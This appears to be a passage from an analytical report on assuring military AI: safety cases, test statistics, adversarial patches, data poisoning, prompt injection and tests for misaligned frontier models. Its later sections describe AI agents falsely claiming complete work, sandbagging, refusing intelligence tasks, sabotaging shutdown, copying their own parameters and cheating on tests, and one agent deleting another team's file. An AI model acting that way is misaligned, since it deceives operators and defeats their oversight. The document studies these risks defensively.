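The first phase, preparation, has eight steps. The classifier's developers would open an assurance plan, describe what the analysts need, and document the system, including foreseeable misuse. They would then record the AI-specific details, such as the model, its data and who is accountable for it. Next they would define the claims, decide what evidence would support each one and who will review it, and assign people, money and dates. Finally, they would write the rules for looking after the system once it is in service. Deciding on the evidence before testing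 helps because a team that has already seen its results may be tempted to choose a requirement those results meet.

In the second phase, the team establishes assurance through repeated rounds of planning an assessment, carrying it out, analysing the results, making improvements and checking that they worked. Early rounds are exploratory. If one showed that the classifier misses vehicles parked under trees, the developers would retrain it with more images of such vehicles. They would then test it on vehicles in open fields as well as under trees, in case the retraining had made something else worse. Later rounds use realistic conditions. The phase ends when the designated people have reviewed the whole case and accepted its top-level claim.

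The third phase, maintenance, lasts as long as the system is in service, and its activities have no fixed order. Staff monitor performance, watch for data drift, collect complaints from operators, control which version each unit runs, and investigate incidents. They reassess the system at regular intervals and after any major change. If the number of flags per flight suddenly halved, they might find that the enemy had repainted its trucks. The classifier would then go back to the second phase.

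The framework leaves its users to decide what level of performance or risk is acceptable and who fills each role. A system counts as "assured" when the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence in the top-level claim and have accepted the case for it, so the standard depends on who they are and how closely they examine the case. When Adler and Klaes discussed assurance cases with industry, insurers and standards bodies, they also found no objective criteria for accepting a case, which meant that two competent auditors could reach different verdicts.

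An official may also sign a case without understanding it. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm what a developer has already decided. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, think the danger of officials signing cases they don't understand is growing, because they face pressure to decide quickly and AI can now draft coherent-looking documents even when nobody understands the system. They want the decision-maker to produce a short assurance case about their own understanding, with evidence that they can explain the safety argument, use it to make predictions and challenge it. They have designed tests of this understanding but have not yet given them to real decision-makers.

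### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a clean run of that length would happen less than one time in twenty.

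A claim that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials therefore needs about 3,000 clean trials. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, puts the exact number at 2,995. Failures raise the requirement steeply, as these figures for 95% confidence illustrate:

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
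| Under 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Under 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| Under 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound from 1.0 to about 1.6 per 1,000, so the trials no longer support the claim of under 1 in 1,000. The team cannot simply continue to 4,742 trials; it has to fix its stopping rule in advance and allow for the second chance to pass. If it plans to stop at 2,995 trials with no failures and continue to 4,742 with one, a system whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 7.6% chance of passing, not 5%. If the developers retrain the model to remove the fault, the earlier clean trials are only indirect evidence about the retrained model.

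By the same reasoning, the drone-image classifier's test does not show that it meets its requirement. The classifier missed 50 of 500 vehicles and gave 10 false alarms on 500 other images, exactly the 10% and 2% that the requirement allows, but the 95% upper bounds are about 12.5% and 3.4%. *R-BED* counts a claim as supported only if the upper bound is at or below a threshold fixed before the test. By that rule both claims about the classifier are "unresolved", which *R-BED* distinguishes from "safe". More testing would not help much if the true miss rate is 10%. The developers need a classifier whose true error rates are below the permitted ones. One of the calculations in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) assumes a true failure rate of about half the permitted one.

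Running 3,000 trials is practical for software that sorts images but may not be for a munition. A force that fired ten a day would need 300 days to support a claim of under 1 in 1,000, and more than 800 years for under 1 in a million. Simulation is faster, but the case then needs another sub-claim, that the simulator behaves like the real world.

### When the calculation does not apply

The rule of three assumes independent trials. Three thousand frames from one flight over one village are not independent, because a classifier that handles one frame correctly will probably handle the next one correctly too. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on object detection by laser sensor, therefore counts units, where a unit is a frame or recorded sequence that the test treats as one independent draw. If each flight is one unit, the test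 requires 3,000 flights.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied the independence assumption for a nuclear power plant's protection system. They found that it can make reliability estimates "extremely optimistic", since software with an unacceptable failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of similar tests. In a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they identified scenarios in which a test record with no failures should give an assessor less confidence than one with some failures.

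The trials must also be representative. Suppose the classifier makes no errors on 3,000 independent summer images. The upper bound on its error rate for summer images is then 1 in 1,000. If one image in ten now contains snow and the classifier gets a fifth of those wrong, its overall error rate is at least 2%, twenty times the bound. The team could not have learned this from the summer data, and a larger summer test would only have made the misleading figure more precise.

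An enemy who reacts causes a deeper problem, because a failure rate is an average over the inputs a system receives and the enemy can change those inputs. An enemy who has found a paint pattern that hides trucks, for example, decides how often the classifier sees it. Testers can still measure how many attempts a skilled attacker needs to find such a pattern, or how well the classifier resists a stated list of attacks. These results are useful, but they apply to the attackers and methods tested and may not hold against new ones.

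Older industries rarely rely on trials alone to show very low failure rates. As Feakins and colleagues explain, an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it did not crash in testing. Assessors can include knowledge of such decisions when they calculate how much testing a system needs. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a statistical method in which relatively high prior confidence in an autonomous vehicle could reduce the failure-free driving it needs to a feasible distance. But that prior confidence also needs evidence, and engineers have much less evidence for a learned model whose parameters they cannot interpret.

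Better tests can also reduce the number of trials needed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if an attack procedure succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attack would provide as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary test prompts. This assumes that an unsafe model fails on one in 1,000 ordinary prompts and a safe model half as often. If the procedure succeeded against 90% of both, the tester would learn nothing from a failed attack. These rates are illustrative, and measuring the real ones would require some models already known to be safe and others known to be unsafe.

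### Rare targets and false alarms

Most of the drone-image classifier's flags were wrong when only one image in a hundred contained a military vehicle, and the share of wrong flags rises as targets become rarer. Suppose an improved version flags 95% of valid targets and only 1% of everything else, and a force uses it to search a populated district where one object in 1,000 is a valid target. Among 100,000 objects, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 targets and wrongly flag 999 of the 99,900 other objects. Only 95 of its 1,094 flags, or about 9%, would be right.

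Most of the flags are wrong because targets are so rare, and catching more of them hardly helps. Even if the classifier found all 100, only 9% of its flags would be right. For a given proportion of targets, the share of flags that are right depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which the classifier flags targets divided by the rate at which it flags other objects. Here it is 95. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, calculates that when one case in 100 is a true one, the ratio must be at least 99 for half of the flags to be right. When one in 1,000 is true, the same formula gives 999. To reach that ratio, the classifier would have to flag fewer than one in 1,050 non-targets, and proving that it does would take more than 3,000 trials on non-targets without a false alarm. For nine flags in ten to be right, it would need a false-alarm rate of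 about one in 9,500, which would take some 28,000 such trials to prove.

Developers can set the classifier to flag only the clearest cases, but it will then miss more of the true targets (*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, 2025). The problem has been familiar in computer security since Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on intrusion detection. Even so, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022), from the US Army Research Laboratory, found no clear understanding in the field of how low the false-alarm rate has to be.

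A second check can help a great deal, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. If a different sensor with the same error rates examined the 1,094 flagged objects, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 targets and only 10 of the 999 others, so nine in ten of the remaining flags would be real targets. A second program that analyses the same photograph, or an analyst who usually agrees with the first program, adds much less. Wolf (2025) argues in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that the legal duty to verify targets applies at every stage, from deciding who or what is a lawful target to confirming identity and location, and that precautions at each stage can reduce the number of false positives.

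### The objection that general-purpose models cannot be assured

Each of these calculations starts from a stated use and a stated limit on failures. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that general-purpose models have neither. Khlaaf and Myers West both work at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry.

The argument starts from the sequence that older industries followed. A society first decides how much risk it will tolerate from a technology. Regulators turn that tolerance into a threshold, engineers derive claims from it, and a safety case demonstrates that the system meets the claims. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks of everyday life. Under industrial safety standards, a safety function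 at the highest level may fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Adler and Klaes reported in 2022 that common image and data classifiers made errors at rates between one in ten and one in 1,000. They add that the standards apply the numerical targets to random hardware faults and not to software, so the comparison indicates the size of the gap but does not prove that any classifier violates the standards.

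No such process has produced thresholds for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West contend that AI companies have set their own instead. They object to Google DeepMind using safety cases to set targets, when a safety case is meant to prove that a system meets a target set by someone else. They also object to claims made without numbers or definitions, such as that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe". In their view, general benchmarks do not solve the problem, because performance on puzzles is weak evidence of performance in command and control. Aviation authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no certificate for vehicles in general.

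They also reject average human performance as a threshold, arguing that machines fail in different and less predictable ways. The British Ministry of Defence, by contrast, accepts that comparison for a route planner, and Lee and colleagues offer a template for arguing that a system is no worse than the one it replaces. The comparison seems reasonable where the errors are similar in kind and severity. It is weaker where one fault in a model can repeat across a thousand units on the same day, since a human planner's mistake would not spread that way.

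Khlaaf and Myers West argue last that lower thresholds would weaken security by allowing the military to use models that an enemy can exploit. They are responding to supporters of rapid adoption, who say that the United States must keep ahead of China. Military models share training data and components with commercial ones, so an attacker could poison or study the public model and use the result against the armed forces. Errors would also accumulate as one AI system passes its output to the next. Khlaaf and Myers West quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use. The mechanism is plausible, but they do not measure how much a looser threshold weakens security or compare that with the harm from fielding a useful system late. In a separate statement, the AI Now Institute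 goes further and finds strong evidence for a moratorium on military uses of AI until sufficient assurance exists.

### How far narrower claims answer the objection

One reply is that testers do not have to assure a general-purpose model for every use. Kaur argues that evaluations are informative about "a specific and computable set of propositions" and should state which ones. The verdicts in *R-BED* likewise hold only for the population, version, period and conditions that the testers specified. A force could, for example, confine a language model to translating maintenance manuals, set a maximum rate of serious errors, and test it on a few thousand independent passages. The model's other abilities would not matter, provided that the surrounding software prevented anybody from using them.

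This reply succeeds for systems with a defined use. The drone-image classifier has a task, stated conditions and a numerical requirement, and a moratorium on all military AI would stop it along with systems that have none of these. Testing for frequent failures is also feasible. Kaur shows that if a model must complete 299 prompts without a harmful response, one with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of being wrongly certified. An existing public benchmark has 520 prompts.

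The reply fails for rare disasters. Kaur compares a model that does harm at a given rate with one that does so half as often. Once the higher rate falls below about one in 70,000, even 100,000 trials without harm cannot halve the odds that the tester has the worse model. Assurance against such events has to come from something other than testing, such as denying the model access to weapons. Barrett and colleagues note that customers could build an argument of this kind more easily if developers supplied safety cases for the models themselves, which they currently do not.

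Narrow claims also become outdated when the model changes. Lee and colleagues observe that suppliers may update a model outside its user's control, which undermines evidence about the earlier version. The Pentagon aims to field new frontier models within 30 days of release, which makes such changes regular. Its demand that contracts allow "any lawful use" also makes it harder to define a model's purpose narrowly. The difficulty is greatest for AI agents, and Richard and colleagues have examined which claims about them testing can still support.

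Khlaaf and Myers West are largely right about thresholds. The official texts don't set a failure rate that would disqualify a system, and Kapusta and colleagues leave that choice to each project. Statistics can establish whether a classifier wrongly flags fewer than one object in 1,000, but someone still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable when the objects are people's cars. If the developer decides, the resulting claim may be true, narrow and well supported but still too weak.

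Their case is less convincing where they dismiss a model's pursuit of its own aims as too speculative for safety engineering, because engineers can assign an owner, controls and tests to a hazard without knowing its rate. Feakins and colleagues share many of their complaints about how AI companies use safety cases, but still include deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, among the hazardous events in their example.

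## Tests of accuracy and of resistance to attack

The most widely quoted accuracy figures for military AI come from Project Maven, the Pentagon's object-recognition programme. Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Air Force Times attributes these figures to Pentagon data reported by Bloomberg in 2024, so they probably describe models that the programme has since replaced.

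Each figure is a single percentage that doesn't separate missed objects from false alarms, so nobody can work out from it how many of Maven's flags were right. Newer official figures are hard to find. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023. On its web page about the programme, *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the agency makes an unquantified promise to tell objects from non-objects "with high accuracy".

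### Accuracy in unfamiliar conditions

Accounts of Maven's early years seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* puts the accuracy of Maven's first algorithm at about 80% one week into combat trials. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were incorrect. Both figures could be true if they measure different things. For example, the drone-image classifier finds 90% of military vehicles, but only 31% of its flags are correct when such vehicles are rare.

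Unfamiliar scenery explains some of the large drops. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Snow in Ukraine also caused trouble, as did Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. These are clear cases of distribution shift, and the missing turrets would have been hard to anticipate.

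Retraining algorithms on new data can restore some accuracy. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Bateman and Manson discuss how American staff collected more satellite images of Ukraine in early 2022 and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, after which the algorithms began to find tanks on the road to Kyiv. But a single algorithm may need 10,000 accurately labelled images, which a force may not have in the first days of a war. Manson also reports that efforts to run automatic target recognition on two types of American attack drone have not succeeded. The algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but they were delivered late and were hard to fit to many kinds of drone.

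A model's confidence can also be a poor guide to its accuracy. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting model was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. A model computes its confidence from its input, and the resulting number is useful only if tests have shown that answers with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. A change in conditions can break that relationship too. An analyst who reviewed only the Air Force model's low-confidence flags would have missed most of its errors.

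Language models can make a different kind of error by inventing an object, a unit or a document that does not exist. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark in which frontier models gave invented answers to roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. When the questions concerned things that did not exist, the rate reached 94%. Newer models may do better, and these figures do not measure performance on military documents.

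The rate of invented answers also depends on how often a model declines to answer. Suppose a model can answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. If it answers all 100, it invents 30 answers. If it declines 20 of the 30 it can't answer correctly, it invents only 10 of its 80 answers. Testers should count refusals and inventions separately, because an intelligence officer can deal with "I don't know" much more easily than with a report of a brigade that doesn't exist.

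Developers may also have trained a model on the questions in a public benchmark. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has begun to address this with a platform that grades models on exclusive data.

### Altered inputs and camouflage

An image model's score for "vehicle" depends on many details that people would ignore. Someone who has the model, or a similar one, can calculate which changes to an image would lower that score the most. The changes may be faint noise across the whole picture or a strong pattern in one small area. Matt Turek of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, described the second kind in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). He said a specially designed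 sticker could make an algorithm overlook a tank or mistake it for a school bus.

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested patches on the roofs of civilian cars. They used 780 images from a fixed camera above a side street for training and 63 for testing. One attacker made a patch with a publicly available detector and similar training images, but did not know how the defender had changed the model. A second attacker knew the defence and the final model. They also printed patches and attached them to real cars. They measured the detector's average confidence that a car was present, with 0.50 as the usual threshold for a detection.

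| Detector | No patch | Attacker without knowledge of the defence | Attacker with full knowledge | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained on images of the street | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Trained on images of the street | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Trained with the ARMOR defence | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Ordinary training on local images made the detector very accurate on clean pictures but left it open to attack. A patch of random pixels did far less harm than a designed one, so covering part of the roof was not the main cause of the harm. These results come from one street and a few dozen test images. A second set of images, taken by a drone over a car park, gave a similar ranking, with smaller losses for the two trained detectors.

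Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, found a much weaker threat. They worked mainly with simulated overhead images and imposed three limits on the attacker. The decal could use only colours that a particular printer had reproduced, it had to fit on a flat panel of the vehicle, and its pattern had to be coarse enough for the camera to see. They then compared each designed decal with an ordinary decal of the same size. Against four object detectors, the design added at most 2.6 percentage points to the failure rate. Models that label every pixel in an image were often more vulnerable, and for one the design added nearly 60 points.

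The decal worked much less often from greater heights. Against one of the pixel-labelling models, it succeeded on 69% of vehicles seen from 19 to 30 metres and on under 4% from 50 to 63 metres. Each pixel covers more ground as the camera climbs, so the pattern blurs. The drone-image classifier works from 200 to 500 metres and might be safe from a small decal, but a sharper camera would preserve more of the pattern and make the attack more effective. Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect in a physical trial, but the trial could rule out only success rates above 13.3%. The simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the two results are compatible.

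The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues' attacker targeted a detector of a known type watching one street. Shrestha and colleagues' decal had to work on many vehicles, from many heights and angles, and mostly against models that its designers had not used. Shrestha and colleagues also compared their decal with an ordinary one, and this comparison reduced its apparent success against detectors by between half and nine-tenths. A study without that comparison could attribute to the pattern failures that any sticker would cause.

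Evidence about whole-vehicle camouflage is even more limited. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale model cars for its "real-world" tests. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) offers patterns closer to existing military camouflage. Defence organisations could use these patterns to test their own detectors, but the paper explicitly makes no claim of physical stealth.

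### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Data poisoning can leave a model with a backdoor, a hidden link between a trigger and a behaviour the attacker wants. The trigger can be a phrase or a mark on a truck's roof.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison. A team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

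The attack worked on models of every size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, and an attacker could easily write that many. A share of 0.1% would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same average length, too many for some attackers to write.

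Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and 13 billion parameters is small for a frontier model. But the researchers also poisoned the later stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The trigger then made a model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Poisoning at this stage is perhaps more worrying for a defence ministry, which may adapt a commercial model with a small set of examples written by contractors.

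The experiments start with the attacker's documents already in the training data, so they do not measure how many a careful filter would catch. They also used language models, so the number 250 should not be applied to image classifiers. Further training on clean data slowly weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. How fast it weakened depended on how the researchers had inserted it, and they could not explain the differences. A developer therefore can't know how much clean training would remove an undiscovered backdoor.

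### Malicious text and stolen models

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it processes as one stream of text, and has no dependable way to tell a real order from a sentence in a document that looks like one. If an agent summarises captured messages, for example, an enemy may have planted a sentence in one of them ordering the agent to ignore reports from a certain district. This attack is called prompt injection. The enemy only has to get text into a document that the agent will read, and needs no access to the model or its training data.

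To defend against prompt injection, developers can filter incoming text, limit what an agent may do after it reads outside material, or require a person to approve its actions. Filters will sometimes block legitimate documents, and limits and approvals reduce the speed that made the agent attractive. Testers should measure the effect of prompt injection on the complete agent, because the damage depends on which tools the agent controls.

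A thief can steal a model by copying its parameter file, or by sending it many inputs, recording its answers and training an imitation on them. Experiments by Wang and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a stolen copy helps an attacker. Their attacker lowered the confidence of the locally trained detector from 0.96 to 0.36 without the defender's model, and to 0.14 with it.

Stealing the parameters therefore helped the attacker, but a public model was enough to do most of the damage. Khlaaf and Myers West warned that an enemy could study a commercial model and use the results against a military one, and this result is small-scale evidence for that. A less closely related detector was harder to fool. When the researchers tested a patch designed for one detector on a much smaller, newer one, the newer detector's confidence fell only from 0.66 to 0.55. Keeping the parameters secret therefore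 protects more when the military model differs substantially from anything an enemy can download. Access controls and query limits make copying harder, but they also slow down legitimate users.

### The Pentagon's research programmes

DARPA's first large programme on these attacks was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception. Most defences at the time worked only against particular attacks, and DARPA's *GARD* describes the programme's aim as protection against broad categories of them. The programme produced Armory, a virtual platform for repeatable tests; a toolbox for attacking and defending models; a dataset for studying physical patches; and sample defences for researchers to practise on. All are open to the public.

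The Pentagon planned to wind the programme down in fiscal 2024 and passed some of its tools to its AI office. Turek called the resulting defences "state-of-the-art" but gave no figures. Outsiders can, however, check the test equipment, which may be the more lasting contribution, since the Pentagon in its budget papers blamed the brittleness of earlier defences partly on weak testing.

The successor, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), began in 2025. DARPA's *SABER* notes that nobody had demonstrated the "theoretical" attacks in operational settings, so the risks to battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". Most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025).

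The programme is building a red team to attack autonomous vehicles in realistic exercises. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four stages: four months of planning, nine months of work on uncrewed ground vehicles, a repeat of that work with drones, and a write-up of the team's tactics. The plan varies how much the attackers know about the system. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), they must also consider several sensors at once. A ground vehicle may carry both colour cameras and a laser sensor, and a printed pattern that fools the cameras may not affect the laser.

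Nathaniel Bastian, the programme manager, told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, sensors, data pipeline or communication links. He said industry is already red-teaming language models but not the older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems, which his programme covers. A force that buys AI agents will therefore need other tests for prompt injection.

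No results from the programme appear to be public yet, and the main ones may not come for some time. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February that BAE Systems had received a $3.9 million contract. In May Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests and would run into 2028. The Pentagon is fielding new models in the meantime.

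### What defences cost and what a pass is worth

Every defence with published measurements has a price, though the prices differ a great deal.

| Defence | How it works | Protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Trains on cars with random patches and blacked-out backgrounds | Average confidence of 0.62 to 0.73 in the main digital tests | Clean confidence of 0.92 instead of 0.96, and 0.65 instead of 0.95 with motion blur |
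| Adversarial training | Trains on attacks calculated during training | Unstable and poor with the side-street images | Up to 20% of clean accuracy in earlier work |
| Randomised smoothing | Combines predictions from many noisy copies of an image | Average confidence below 0.50 under attack | Thousands of runs for each frame |
| Patch filters | Find suspicious areas and mask them | Average confidence below 0.50 under attack | An extra step for every image, and some patches escape |
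| More clean training | Continues training without poisoned data | Slowly weakens some backdoors | Computing time, with no guarantee of removal |

The first four rows are based on work by Wang and colleagues, and the last on work by Souly and colleagues. ARMOR seems to lose little accuracy on sharp images, and it needs no extra labels. The loss under motion blur is more serious for a military buyer, because a fast drone produces blurred images every day, whereas an enemy may never use a patch. For the drone-image classifier, a project team would have to compare the extra vehicles missed on ordinary flights with those that an attacker might hide. To do that well, the team would need an estimate of how likely the attack is.

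ARMOR also shows that a tester who stops after one attack can report a success that a stronger attack would overturn. Against the first attacker with full knowledge, it kept an average confidence of 0.62. The researchers then changed the attack in several ways, and the best version lowered the figure to 0.48, just under the detection threshold.

Results for PAD, a filter that looks for patches and masks them, differ between studies. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that attacks adapted to each defence substantially bypassed many existing defences but left PAD largely unaffected. PAD often failed on Wang and colleagues' side-street images, perhaps because the patches were smooth and the street contained other cluttered areas. Both results may be correct, but a buyer who had read only the first study would expect too much from PAD.

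A failed test is better evidence than a passed one, because a single printed patch that reliably hides a truck under the stated conditions disproves the claim that the classifier resists such patches there, however many others it has withstood. The failure alone doesn't establish how dangerous the weakness would be in war. When Shrestha and colleagues fitted a separate patch to each of 24 images, the attack succeeded on all of them, but a single printable decal for every vehicle succeeded on only 42% of the images. An enemy can't know in advance which picture a drone will take, so the first figure is an upper limit rather than a forecast.

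Passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks tried, by attackers with the knowledge assumed, under the conditions tested. *Measuring Security*, a British training card made with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, accepts that absolute security may be impossible and says the level needed depends on a system's use, the consequences of failure and the likely enemy. Calling the drone-image classifier "resistant to attack" is therefore too broad. A team could defend the narrower claim that printed roof patches up to two metres wide, made by skilled attackers without a copy of the model, hid no more than a stated share of trucks from the named camera at 200 to 500 metres.

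## Tests for misaligned behaviour in frontier models

A frontier model can fail a military user even when it is accurate and nobody has attacked it. An agent might report that it has checked forty intelligence reports after opening only six, because its training rewarded answers that looked complete. Safety researchers class this behaviour as misalignment, because the agent's aim is to look thorough rather than to check the reports.

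A model can also follow its developer's rules and still conflict with its user's goals, as Pistillo and Stix (2025) point out in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, a memorandum from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. A company may train a model to protect privacy and avoid helping with serious harm. If an intelligence agency then asks it to analyse intercepted messages, the model might refuse or do deliberately poor work. The agency would notice a refusal but might miss the poor work. Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, also misleads testers, because a model that sandbags in an evaluation looks less capable than it is.

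A model is scheming when it pursues a misaligned aim while hiding its aims or abilities. In simulations, models have tried to sabotage their shutdown mechanism and to copy what appeared to be their own parameters to an outside server. In some of these experiments, researchers gave the model the conflicting goal, so the results are better evidence of a model's capabilities than of its tendencies. Pistillo and Stix cite preliminary evidence of scheming without a supplied goal, but accept that scheming by the models of 2025 may not have posed an imminent danger.

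### Reliability and governability as things to test

A Pentagon guidebook describes a reliable system as one that consistently does its job well and also avoids unwanted behaviour. Accuracy tests mostly concern the first half. Pistillo and Stix propose testing the second half by giving a model opportunities for misconduct and looking for at least eight behaviours:

- Oversight subversion: disabling the mechanism that monitors it.
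- Self-exfiltration: copying what it takes to be its own parameters elsewhere.
- Sandbagging: underperforming on purpose.
- Sabotage: undermining a task or a system.
- Covert whistleblowing: reporting information without informing the user.
- Reward hacking: gaming the measure that scores its work.
- Covert privilege escalation: secretly using a restricted tool.
- Intentional lying: misrepresenting facts, including its own actions.

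They compare this to a background check, because no test they know of can prove a model will behave as intended, and testers can only look for reasons to doubt that it will. To assess governability, they would also test whether the safeguards around a model could contain it if it misbehaved.

Agencies would run these tests first in a closed environment during development, then in realistic use, starting with unclassified information, few permissions and low stakes. If a model misbehaved in realistic use, it would return to the closed environment for closer study. Agencies would write the acceptable failure rates into the test plan before seeing results. For the agent that searches intelligence reports, a team might plan 299 independent runs in which some reports will not open, and fail the agent if it falsely claims a complete search in any of them. If it made no false claims, the results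 would support a rate under 1 in 100 in similar conditions. An acceptable rate is much harder to set for self-exfiltration, because a single success could be a disaster.

Pistillo and Stix also want these rates in contracts. The Pentagon signed flexible prototype agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in mid-2025, and under this proposal a company would have to meet the agreed rates to win a production contract. The assessment framework that Congress has ordered by June 2027 is another opportunity, according to Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). NSPM-11, which requires agencies to be able to shape a model's internal behaviour, is a third.

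### How often agents cheat

Reward hacking is the easiest of the eight behaviours to count. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, that includes a test of it. The test measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of the task and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent told to free space in a shared store deleted a file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

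| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable parameters | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A defence buyer could use these figures to rule out the worst models for work with little supervision, but they are less useful for choosing among the best. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a buyer with a 5% limit could not tell whether the model met it. The results are also a reason to approve individual models rather than companies, since two of Google's models differ by more than 50 percentage points. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. It pays for the public tests itself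 but also sells private evaluations to developers, which is a possible conflict of interest.

Rates of cheating vary widely between tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. In *Every Model Cheats*, published by the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. With the basic instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time but only 26.1% without cheating, so a buyer who saw only the pass rate would have overestimated their skill by more than half. Strict instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to.

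Asking an agent what it did is a poor way to check for misconduct. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that all five frontier models in a set of cyber tests took prohibited shortcuts. When questioned later, the models described their conduct as wrong in fewer than half of cases, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the program that reviewed the runs may have missed some cases.

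### The attack on Hugging Face

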